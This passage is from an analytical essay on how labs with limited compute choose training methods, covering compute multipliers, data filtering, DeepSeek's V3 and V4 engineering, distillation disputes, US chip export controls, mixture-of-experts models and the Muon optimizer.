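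Henry Josephson, who manages research at the same laboratory, drew a stronger conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter. He wrote that the largest advances needed a lot of compute both to develop and to validate. He estimated that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the total gain, and argued that this gives labs with large-scale compute a significant research advantage.

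The main reply was that the important question is whether researchers can find methods that work at large scale by running mostly small experiments, not whether those methods work equally well at small scale. The Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention all first appeared in experiments of around 10^19 FLOP. One H100 could do that much computation in several hours, and a frontier training run uses about ten million times more.

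The Chicago group's own numbers for the Transformer support the reply. The group estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain from the translation models in the original 2017 paper, which took between 3 × 10^18 and 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train. A gain that large is easy to detect in such small runs. Gundlach and colleagues found the Transformer six to eight times as efficient as an LSTM at only about 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP.

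Multi-query attention is a poor example for a different reason. In a Transformer, each new token draws on the earlier ones through many parallel "heads", and the model stores separate data about the earlier tokens for each head. Multi-query attention makes all the heads share one set of data, which speeds up text generation. With 32 heads, the stored data shrinks 32-fold whatever the size of the model, so the benefit can be worked out without a large experiment. The method was not meant to lower training loss, the quantity the Chicago experiments measured.

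Sanderson and colleagues now accept much of this. The current version of their paper says that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent methods in small experiments, and that the label describes where the benefits become substantial. Discovery, which means noticing that a method may be worth pursuing, usually happens in a small run and is separate from validation, which means showing that the method still helps, and by how much, in runs near the size of the model that will use it.

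Developing a version of a method that works at scale can take far more compute than first trying the method. If the first modern mixture-of-experts experiments took about 10^19 FLOP, then DeepSeek's 2024 paper on its own version of the design used more than 10,000 times as much, since Barnett's catalogue puts it at 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A small lab could have run the first experiments but would have struggled to pay for DeepSeek's. Even DeepSeek's would be a small test at a frontier lab, where a test using 1% of the compute of a run like Grok 4's would take 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 40 times as much.

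The correction to Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws shows that some discoveries do need scale. On Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the better balance between model size and training data saves about 1% of compute at 10^19 FLOP, which no small experiment would detect. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the error survived until 2022 because it wasted little compute until training runs became very large, and because exposing it required an expensive series of big runs. DeepMind could afford those runs, but few universities could have. So only one of the two changes behind most of the measured progress was detectable in small experiments.

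Small experiments can sometimes show that a method will improve with scale, even if they can't show by how much. Gundlach and colleagues measured the difference between the Transformer and LSTM scaling exponents in three days on eight older Nvidia V100 chips. A small lab can therefore learn more by fitting a curve through experiments of several sizes than by running a single comparison. But the researchers already knew which design had won, and a group testing an unfamiliar method would have more trouble telling a real difference in exponents from poor tuning. They also found that tuning can change even established results. SGD, an old, simple optimizer, had a reputation for working badly on Transformers, but with the right settings it came within a factor of two of the standard optimizer.

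The reply is still open to doubt, because the Transformer and mixture of experts are unusually large advances, which are probably the easiest kind to spot in a small test. The more modest and specialised methods in a frontier lab's backlog could be harder to predict, and outsiders can't check. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods hurt small models but help large ones. Small labs would discard these methods, and a list of published successes would contain few of them.

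Josephson writes that leading labs can run routine experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s. Running 100 H100s for a week provides about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, more than was used to develop each of 25 of Barnett's 36 methods, and costs $25,000 to $50,000. For a frontier lab this is a cheap early test. For a university group it may be a large part of the year's compute, so the group has to rely more on theory and judgment when choosing what to try.

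Forethought argues that more compute also makes scale-dependent methods easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a factor of about 100, and a large lab would need little judgment to see the advantage. If so, a smaller lab has only a limited time to find such a method first, because each increase in frontier compute makes it more obvious to larger labs. A slowdown in scaling would give smaller labs more time, but methods that only work better at even larger scales would stay hidden from everyone.

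### Improvements in data

Better training data looks promising for small labs. In Patel and Han's experiment, it gave a multiplier of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better training recipes, and their largest runs took only 10^19 FLOP. They compared models by benchmark scores because loss isn't a fair measure for comparing models trained on different text.

Used together, however, the newest data and newest recipe gave a multiplier of about 15, whereas multiplying their separate gains would predict 44. Gundlach and colleagues saw the same kind of shortfall when they combined architectural changes. The combined gain works out to 1.57-fold a year, well below Epoch AI's earlier estimate of threefold for pretraining as a whole.

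The gains may also change at larger scale, probably growing for better recipes and shrinking for better data selection. Patel and Han think the main value of better recipes was that they made very large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable and memory use manageable. A test at 10^19 FLOP measures almost none of this value. Careful data selection should matter most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text.

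Experiments at Stanford support the second half of this. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) randomly sampled 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web, and made five filtered versions of the sample. The filters removed text such as repetitive or non-English pages, and the strictest kept only 2.1% of the text. The researchers trained models of different sizes on each version for as long as it took to get the best result.

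The unfiltered text gave the worst of the six models when compute was low, but it beat every filter once the model had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough. Filtering leaves less text, so a large model on a long run trains on the same text many times, and repeated text helps less than new text, even poor new text. The 330-million-parameter model even benefited from extra web pages whose words the researchers had shuffled.

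A lab that chose its data filter in small tests would choose one that is too strict for a large run. Some filtering should probably still help today's frontier models, but with a looser filter than the one that works best in small experiments. Extrapolating from their results, Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, training on completely unfiltered text might overtake training on text from a standard filter at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4. A small lab's work on filters is therefore useful to a large lab mainly as a starting point, and the large lab has to find the right strictness itself.

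Outsiders can't match some data advantages even when the experiments take little compute. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* notes that DeepMind's Gopher models from 2021 matched two public model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on a test of common-sense sentence completion while using about a tenth of the compute. They did so even though Gopher used Kaplan and colleagues' less efficient balance between model size and data, and the Gopher paper describes no method that obviously explains the lead. One possible explanation is unpublished technique. Another, raised in reply to the post, is that Gopher trained on about 20 times as much text from books as the public collection contained. Either way, the public groups could not have learned from published research how to match Gopher's efficiency on this test.

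The choice of methods seems to matter more for models below the frontier than for those at it, so labs that can't afford scale have more to gain from choosing well. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes a statistical analysis of 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025, which separated the effects of compute, progress shared across the field and each company's own advantages. Scale alone explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, while shared advances and proprietary techniques mattered considerably more for models below it.

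## How labs with limited compute choose methods

A lab with limited compute has much the same untried methods to choose from as a frontier lab but can test far fewer of them. Whether a method is worth testing depends on how much compute a convincing test takes, how likely the method is to keep working at the scale of the lab's final run, and how large its compute multiplier is at that scale.

### The choice as a budget problem

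Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has $10 million for its next model. It could spend everything on one run with a recipe it knows, or spend $2 million on 20 trials of new methods and $8 million on the final run. Each method has a 20% chance of working in the final run, and each one that works has a multiplier of 1.2. The last column gives the cost of an equally good run with the old recipe.

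| Methods that work | Chance | Equivalent run with the old recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $8.0 million |
| 1 | 6% | $9.6 million |
| 2 | 14% | $11.5 million |
| 3 | 21% | $13.8 million |
| 4 | 22% | $16.6 million |
| 5 or more | 37% | $19.9 million or more |

Testing beats the single $10 million run about 93% of the time. That estimate is too optimistic because it assumes that the gains multiply, and experiments that combined several improvements gained much less than the product. If the combined gain were only half as large on a logarithmic scale, the lab would need three successes to come out ahead, and it would get fewer than three about a fifth of the time.

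For a test that is small next to the budget, the general rule is that it is worth running when

p · ln(m) > t / B

Here p is the chance that the method works at the target size, m is its multiplier, t is the compute used by the test, and B is the lab's compute budget. The left side is the expected gain, and the right side is roughly what the final run loses when the test uses part of the budget. The formula uses a logarithm because multipliers compound. Three more invented candidates show how the budget changes the answer.

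| Candidate | Test cost | p | m | Expected gain | Share of a $10 million budget | Share of a $1 billion budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact speed-up | $20,000 | 90% | 1.1 | 0.086 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| Change that shows up in small runs | $100,000 | 20% | 1.2 | 0.036 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Design that helps only in large runs | $2 million | 10% | 3 | 0.110 | 0.2 | 0.002 |

The lab with $10 million should skip the last candidate, although that candidate has by far the largest multiplier. The lab with $1 billion should test all three, even if it agrees with the other lab on every estimate. The two labs would make the same choice if the richer lab needed a proportionally larger test, as it might if its final run were also a hundred times larger.

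The hardest number to estimate is p. A small lab has one advantage in estimating it, because its final run is closer in size to its tests. After testing at 10^21 FLOP, a lab that trains at 10^24 has to extrapolate by a factor of 1,000, while a lab that trains at 10^26 has to extrapolate by a factor of 100,000.

### Methods that suit a small budget

Exact speed-ups come first because they can't change what the model learns, so p is close to 1 and t is tiny. Most of the methods in Barnett's catalogue that took almost no compute are exact speed-ups.

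Methods that reduce the compute needed to run a finished model also suit small labs. Engineers can often calculate the reduction from the design, so the lab only has to check that the model is no worse. These methods also save compute during training, because in reinforcement learning the model generates a great many attempts.

Better data is also a good option for labs with limited compute. The main risk is that a filter chosen in small tests will be too strict for a huge run, but that matters less to a lab that will never do one.

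A lab can also skip pretraining by starting from open weights, the published parameters of a trained model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining and 5,000 for post-training. A group that downloads the base model can therefore try its own post-training ideas with a tiny fraction of the compute that went into the model. Its results also apply directly to a large model, so it doesn't need to extrapolate from a small one.

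### DeepSeek-V3 and its memory-saving attention

DeepSeek may not count as a small lab, but it has described its choices in unusual detail. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4.

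One of its main savings is multi-head latent attention, which, like multi-query attention, shrinks the data a model stores about earlier tokens. In ordinary attention, the model stores a key and a value, both lists of numbers, for each token and head. Engineers call these stored keys and values the KV cache. To process a new token, the model compares that token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens to decide how much of each earlier value to take in. In long conversations, reading the cache limits speed more than arithmetic does.

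DeepSeek's version works as follows:

1. The model multiplies its internal representation of a token, h, by a matrix to get a much shorter list, c = W·h.
2. It stores c instead of the keys and values of all the heads.
3. When a later token needs them, two other matrices expand c back into a key and a value for every head.
4. The usual way of marking a token's position rotates its key, which doesn't combine well with the compression. The model therefore also stores one short extra key that carries the position, and joins it to every head's key.

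Training adjusts these matrices along with the rest of the model, so the model learns which information to keep. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a cache of about 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3, against 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 328 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. With two bytes per number and 61 layers, DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per layer for each token. For a document of 100,000 tokens, it needs about 7 gigabytes and Llama 3.1 405B needs about 52.

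The saving follows from the design, so no experiment is needed to confirm it. Compression might have hurt quality, but DeepSeek had already tested that in DeepSeek-V2, a model with 236 billion parameters. By the time it planned V3, the lab had already spent the compute for this test, and the probability that the method would work was high.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

Developers usually train large models with 16-bit numbers. Eight-bit numbers take half the memory and in theory let a chip multiply matrices twice as fast, but rounding errors can ruin training. DeepSeek dealt with these errors in three ways.

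First, it used 8-bit numbers only in the large matrix multiplications, where most of the arithmetic happens. It kept more precise numbers for sensitive parts such as attention, normalization and the choice of experts, and a precise master copy of the parameters so that small updates were not lost to rounding.

An 8-bit number has a narrow range, so software scales each group of numbers to fit its largest member, and one extreme value can make the rest inaccurate. In a simplified format with 127 evenly spaced steps, a group whose largest value is 1,270 can hold only multiples of 10, so a value of 3 becomes 0. Real 8-bit formats have uneven steps, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups so that an extreme value affects only its own group. It used groups of 128 for the signals passing through the model and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters.

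The last problem was the H800 chip's limited precision. A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products, and in 8-bit mode the chip keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. DeepSeek measured errors of up to nearly 2% with 4,096 products, so it moved the partial total into a 32-bit register after every 128 products.

DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on models of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, using about a trillion tokens. The loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a loss of about 1.87 for a model trained with V3's compute, so the difference is under 0.005. Making up that difference would take about 20% more compute. 8-bit training was therefore probably worthwhile even if the speedup was well under the theoretical doubling.

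Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, but Zhao and colleagues know of no large open model that used it before DeepSeek-V3. Using it mostly took careful engineering, which a lab with strong engineers and few chips can do.

### What the published cost leaves out

DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 became famous in early 2025. It multiplies chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

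| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the total covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also counts only chip time, which leaves out salaries. DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series to teach V3 some of its reasoning ability, and that model's training is not in the table.

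The 8-bit test gives a sense of how much compute the missing experiments used. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, V2 takes about 155 billion FLOP per training token and V3 takes 250 billion, so training a V2-sized model on a trillion tokens uses about 4% as much compute as V3's pretraining. Checking this one method at that size took two such runs, or roughly 8%. DeepSeek's full research budget for V3 is not public. If its final run took the same share of research compute as the runs at MiniMax or Z.ai did, the total would have been about $25 million to $45 million.

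The final-run figure is still useful for comparing scale. It is only slightly more than the roughly $4 million OpenAI would spend on one test at 1% of GPT-4.5's compute.

### How small tests stand in for large runs

DeepSeek did not have enough compute to test each method in a full-sized model. Zhao and colleagues describe extensive trials on small models, followed by a little tuning at large scale and then one full run with everything included. Some methods were rejected despite good quality results. DeepSeek developed a number format to compress the data passing between chips, and in dense models of about 7 billion parameters it gave better accuracy than standard 8-bit formats. But converting to and from the format could add 50% to 100% to communication overhead on existing chips, so DeepSeek left it out of V3.

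*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) shows how a university group can judge a method from a series of small tests, or proxy runs. The researchers, from New York University and a small company called Q Labs, studied models that gain layers partway through training. They trained these models and standard Transformers at a range of small sizes and fitted a scaling law to each design. They then trained one model with eight times the largest compute in the fit, and its loss matched the predicted curve.

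The growing model had a compute multiplier of 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21, the size of the check run. At $1,000 to $2,000 per 10^21 FLOP, that run would cost a few thousand dollars at most. The team projects a multiplier of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP, but that is an extrapolation to about 8,000 times the compute of the largest run. The model also used about a twentieth of the compute of a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to match it on a set of benchmarks. The new design accounts for a factor of 1.8 in that saving. The remaining factor of about 11 comes from better data and other advances since 2020, which would also benefit a standard Transformer.

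Proxy runs give misleading results when the training settings, called hyperparameters, are wrong. The most important is the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and its best value usually changes as a model grows. Chen and colleagues fitted settings separately for every design, because a design with badly scaled settings looks worse than it is. Tuning a large model directly would take many large runs, so labs look for rules that carry good settings over from a small model. A widely used set of rules, μP, rescales parts of the model so that the best settings stay nearly constant as it gets wider. With common optimizers, it divides the learning rate of the inner layers by the increase in width. If 0.004 is best for those layers in a small model, a model 32 times as wide should use 0.000125. If the small model takes 0.1% of the compute of the large one, a lab can try 100 settings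 with a tenth of the compute of one large run.

DeepSeek's newest models use similar training settings at different sizes. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), covers a Flash model with 284 billion parameters and a Pro model with 1.6 trillion. Both use the same momentum and weight decay, and the peak learning rate falls only from 0.00027 for Flash to 0.0002 for Pro.

Public speed-run contests make proxy runs even cheaper. In the best-known one, entrants train a model the size of a small GPT-2 on eight H100 chips and compete to reach a fixed loss in the least time. The starting recipe took about 45 minutes, or $9 to $18 of chip time, and later records are under three minutes. Others can check each claim because the target is fixed and the code is public. Muon, the optimizer in DeepSeek-V4, first drew attention in this contest. Most tricks that save seconds in such a small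 run probably won't help a large one, but they can still be worth trying under the budget rule because t is almost zero.

### What a university can afford

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Michigan and KAIST, studies models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For the largest model, one pass over the main dataset of 100 million tokens takes about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, which costs around a dollar if the chips are used efficiently. The main comparison took 50 final runs, covering five model sizes, two recipes and five random seeds, in addition to a search for good settings. Few labs could repeat a frontier-sized run even twice, but at this scale repetition let the researchers detect a gain as small as 0.006 in loss, which ordinary variation between single runs could hide.

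Their choice of problem also suits a small budget. Frontier labs expect to run short of new text and to train on the same text many times. A university can't reach that point by using more compute, but it can by using less text. The group trained each model on the normal text and on a copy with random tokens hidden, predicting the next token in both cases:

L = L(x) + λ·L(x̃)

Here x is the text, x̃ is the copy with hidden tokens, and λ sets how much the copy counts. A model that has memorised its training text can't rely on exact phrases when some of the words are missing. The method lowered the loss in every comparison, by about 0.006 in the smallest model and 0.03 in the largest, and the group estimates that it helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much new text. It needs more compute per step, so it makes sense only for a lab limited by data rather than compute. It is unknown whether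 the gain keeps growing beyond 1.4 billion parameters.

Researchers have studied shortages of compute less than one might expect. Dwyer concludes in his literature review that they have not sufficiently tested whether scaling laws derived on large companies' infrastructure still hold on small hardware.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. An outsider who can only buy answers from a commercial model trains on pairs of questions and answers. A lab that owns the stronger model, called the teacher, can also train on the probabilities that model assigns to each possible next token.

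For V4, DeepSeek used its own teachers. It trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, using reinforcement learning for each, and then merged their skills into one student model. The student writes an answer, and at each token training compares its probabilities q with the teacher's probabilities p and reduces

KL = Σ q(x)·ln(q(x)/p(x))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens x and is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If the student gives two tokens 50% each where the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, the penalty is about 0.51. The student gets a correction at every token, whereas basic reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole attempt. Training specialists separately also lets a lab try a new recipe in one area without risking the others.

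By the budget rule, distillation is an excellent choice for a lab that is behind. The teacher already has the skill, which shows that a model can learn it, so p is high. The lab also avoids much of the trial and error that went into developing the skill. Distillation is better for catching up than for moving ahead, and it requires access to the teacher.

That access is now seriously disputed. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story from November 2026, reports that Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot, a Beijing lab that makes the Kimi models. Moonshot has said that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from original changes to the architecture. One of Reuters' anonymous sources said that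 better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship. If so, Z.ai's schedule depended partly on outputs from American models, but one anonymous source isn't enough to establish how much.

### What Chinese labs chose in 2026

DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token. Training it on 33 trillion tokens took about 10^25 FLOP, three times V3's compute and about half of GPT-4's. DeepSeek scaled up, but its most visible design work went into reducing the computing resources needed to process long texts.

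V4 alternates two kinds of compressed attention. One merges every four earlier tokens into a single stored entry, and in the Pro model each new token attends to only the 1,024 most relevant entries. The other merges every 128 tokens into one entry, and each new token attends to all the entries, about 7,800 for a million tokens. At that length V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor V3.2, and a tenth as much cache. The smaller V4-Flash beat V3.2's base model on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks while using about a third as many parameters per token.

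DeepSeek published tests of at least one important part of V4 before releasing the model. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Touts New Training Method as China Pushes AI Efficiency* (2026) described a DeepSeek paper that built on ByteDance's earlier work on the connections between a model's layers. ByteDance's method tended to become unstable in deep models, so DeepSeek added a constraint that stops the signal from growing as it passes through the layers. It tested the method on models of 3 billion to 27 billion parameters. V4-Pro, which uses the method, is about 60 times as large as the biggest of these.

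Sudden jumps in the loss still interrupted the full training run, and DeepSeek found two fixes that worked, though it did not fully understand why. It also kept many components that it had already tested, "to minimize risk", and admits that the result is relatively complex. A lab with more compute could remove components one at a time in large runs to see which ones matter. For a lab that can do only a few such runs, keeping a possibly useless component takes less compute than testing whether it helps.

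Moonshot relied more on scale. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), its Kimi K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters, came close to the frontier on release in July 2026, and sold for $15 per million output tokens, which was not a discount price. Z.ai pursued both scale and new designs. In November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let the model match others with two to three trillion. Its delayed flagship, GLM-5.5, has roughly three trillion parameters.

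The 2026 releases suggest that these labs use efficient methods to complement scale. The labs build larger models when they have the chips and fall back on improving an existing model when they don't.

### Whether chip shortages forced useful invention

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A popular view is that the restrictions backfired by forcing Chinese labs to invent better methods. Bloomberg wrote that the restrictions had pushed researchers towards unconventional methods and architectures. Mint's 2025 article *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* credited a "relentless focus on efficiency" with breakthroughs.

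V3's design is the best evidence for this view. Nvidia cut the speed of the links between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to make the H800 legal to sell in China. V3 spreads its experts over many chips, so each token's data has to travel between them, and at first communication took about as long as computation. DeepSeek wrote software to do both at the same time. It also changed the model so that each token's eight experts, which could have been in eight different servers, are in at most four. This halves the worst-case traffic over the slow network between servers.

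DeepSeek would have had less reason to do this work without the restrictions. But the work compensates for a particular limitation, and V4 no longer has the four-server limit. Latent attention and 8-bit training are more widely useful because they save memory and time on any chip. A lab with unlimited access to H100s would also want them, so they are weak evidence that scarcity was necessary.

Hindustan Times' *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, a 2025 opinion piece, argued that Z.ai's GLM-4.5 proved the restrictions counterproductive, because it ran on only eight Nvidia H20 chips and cost 13% as much as DeepSeek's model. Those figures are for running the finished model and don't show how many chips Z.ai needed to develop it. Such comparisons also can't show how much of a model's performance came from new methods and how much from distilling other models.

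Labs with limited compute mostly say that the shortage holds them back. DeepSeek designed V3's network to connect up to 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the network to just over two thousand. Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* that in July 2026 Liang, DeepSeek's founder, said China's AI industry trailed America's by six to 18 months, mainly because it lacked computing power, not talent. Liang has an interest in saying this, since he needs chips and wants to keep his researchers, but DeepSeek's actions fit his claim. When it released V4, it warned customers that a shortage of high-end chips limited how much of the Pro model it could offer, and it expected prices to fall once Huawei delivered more Ascend chips.

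Working around the chip shortage also took up research time. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* cites reporting by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that V4 was late partly because DeepSeek was moving its training software from Nvidia to Huawei chips, and that DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025. DeepSeek also put off training an image-generation model because it lacked compute and cash. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had trained V4 on Huawei's chips, while ChinaTalk concluded that it had still trained on Nvidia's. Either way, engineers spent months on work that a lab with enough Nvidia chips could have skipped.

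According to Mint's article, chip limits hurt labs most when they tried to run their models for customers. The article gives this as one reason for releasing open weights, since companies abroad with better chips could then host the models. DeepSeek's V4 needs less compute to process long texts, and its V3 uses a smaller cache. Both changes help a lab serve customers with limited chips, so the shortage probably influenced which methods DeepSeek worked on, even if it slowed the company overall.

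New American rules will provide another test of the two views. Since November 19, 2026, certain overseas data centres have needed permission to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects limits on distillation to slow post-training soon and limits on rented compute to greatly affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. If scarcity is the main driver of invention, the labs that rent the most should find ways to keep up their pace. But according to a Reuters source, Moonshot, which prefers overseas providers, thinks the time between its major releases could stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses access to them entirely. That would delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027.

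## Which labs tried each method first

DeepSeek used mixture of experts and reinforcement learning to get more from its limited chips, but it was not the first lab to use either. Usually one group proposes a method, another tries it in a large model, and a third may be the first to sell a product that uses it. Dated papers and releases show this order for five methods, at least where the groups published what they did.

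In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) traced 26 innovations in the ten largest publicly documented language models of June 2023 to the earliest paper they could find for each. Google, counted separately from DeepMind, originated 14, OpenAI five and Meta three. The ten models used Google's innovations 55 times, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times. Each company's innovations were used about four times on average, so Google led by originating more innovations rather than more popular ones.

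The count can't show how often universities came first, because it leaves out innovations whose authors all worked in academia, such as the Adam optimizer. It also leaves out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, because too little about them was public. Even published ideas were sometimes hard to date. Cottier and colleagues credited one paper with pre-normalization, a change that makes Transformers more stable to train, while a later Nvidia paper cites OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT for it.

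Barnett's 2025 catalogue is the closest thing to an update of the 2023 count, and it includes academic work. Universities introduced seven of its 36 innovations, and DeepSeek, which doesn't appear in the earlier count, introduced five.

### Mixture of experts

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are small networks that replace the feed-forward part of a layer, which holds most of the parameters. A small router scores the experts for each token, and only the k experts with the highest scores process it:

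y = Σ g_i(x)·E_i(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Here x is the model's internal representation of the token, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_i(x) is the weight the router gives it. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses about 33 billion for each token, because it runs only 8 of the 384 experts in a layer. It needs about as much arithmetic as a small model but as much memory as a large one. The lab also has to keep the router from sending most tokens to a few experts and leaving the others mostly unused.

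Academics at MIT and the University of Toronto proposed mixtures of experts in 1991. Cottier and colleagues credit the version in today's language models to a 2017 paper by Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google. Google tested the design at 1.6 trillion parameters in its 2021 Switch Transformer. But it did not use the design in PaLM, its largest model of 2022, which ran all 540 billion of its parameters for every token.

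Outside reports in 2023 described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts, which OpenAI did not confirm. If the reports were right, OpenAI trained a frontier model with this design in 2022, well before it spread among open models. The spread began in December 2023, when the French startup Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, which uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token. Google said in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 used the design. Meta left it out of Llama 3 to keep training stable, then adopted it for Llama 4 in 2025.

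By September 2026, nearly all strong open models were mixtures of experts. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Alibaba, lists eleven of the best, and ten use this design. Those ten use roughly 3% to 6% of their parameters to generate each token.

Smaller labs made the design more efficient. DeepSeek proposed replacing a few large experts with many small ones, which gives the router more combinations to choose from. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a test of this idea on two models, each with 2 billion active parameters out of 17.8 billion. One ran 2 of 32 experts (496 possible combinations), and the other ran 8 of 128 smaller ones (1.4 trillion). After 500 billion tokens, the second model scored higher on a mathematics benchmark (24.1 against 19.6) and a coding benchmark (32.5 against 29.7), but was hardly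 better on general knowledge. Each run took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or roughly $6,000 to $12,000 of chip time at the prices used earlier.

Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports small experiments that held the number of active experts fixed and raised the total. To reach the same loss, running one expert in 48 took 1.69 times less compute than running one in 8, but only 1.15 times less than running one in 32. More experts also made the model harder to run, so Moonshot stopped at one in 48.

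### Muon

Most labs used the optimizer Adam or its variant AdamW. At each training step, these start from the gradient, which shows how changing each parameter would affect the loss, and set the size of the change separately for each parameter. Muon treats a whole matrix of parameters at once:

1. It adds the new gradient to a running average of earlier ones, M = μ·M + G.
2. It converts M into a matrix O that points in the same directions but with nearly equal strength in each.
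3. It updates the parameters, W = W − η·O, where η is the learning rate.

The second step matters most. A matrix has a set of strengths, called singular values, one for each direction in which it acts. In a raw update a few are usually large and the rest tiny, so the model learns mainly along a few dominant directions. Muon pushes all of them towards 1. Calculating this exactly would be slow, so Muon repeatedly multiplies matrices in a way that applies a formula to every singular value x:

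f(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

A singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two, then varies between about 0.7 and 1.1. That is close enough to 1 for training, and chips multiply matrices very quickly.

Independent researchers, academics and startup staff wrote *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which describes an optimizer that improved the record in the GPT-2 speed-run contest by a factor of 1.35. The paper also lists a model that matched the largest GPT-2 for $175 of compute. They could draw on earlier work, since Google researchers had published a related optimizer, Shampoo, in 2018.

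Moonshot was the first lab to publish a large-scale test of Muon. At first, Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, traced this to some weights that kept growing. They found the problem by training an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, a run that would now cost under $1,000. They also found that the size of Muon's updates depended on the shape of each matrix, and rescaled them to match AdamW's typical updates so the lab could reuse the learning rate it had already tuned for AdamW. With both problems fixed, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss.

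Another problem appeared only at a larger size, as the stages of Moonshot's work show.

| Model | Active parameters | What went wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling test | 0.8 billion | Some weights kept growing | Shrink all weights slightly at every step |
| Larger test before Kimi K2 | 9 billion | Attention scores passed 1,000, which can derail training | Shrink the query and key weights whenever a score passes 100 |
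| Kimi K2 | 33 billion | Nothing reported | |

The second fix works on one attention head at a time. If a head's largest score is 400, Moonshot halves its query and key weights, which lowers the score to 100. Kimi K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The run took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, 30 times as much as training Moonlight, the model Moonshot released with its first Muon paper.

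Muon suited Moonshot because good training text was getting scarce, and a better optimizer lets a model learn more from each token. Muon also saves memory, since it stores one running average per parameter where AdamW stores two. However, it needs extra arithmetic at each step, and *Dion2* (2025) points out that this grows faster than the matrices do. A mixture of experts keeps most matrices small, so a lab that already used one could adopt Muon with modest extra computation.

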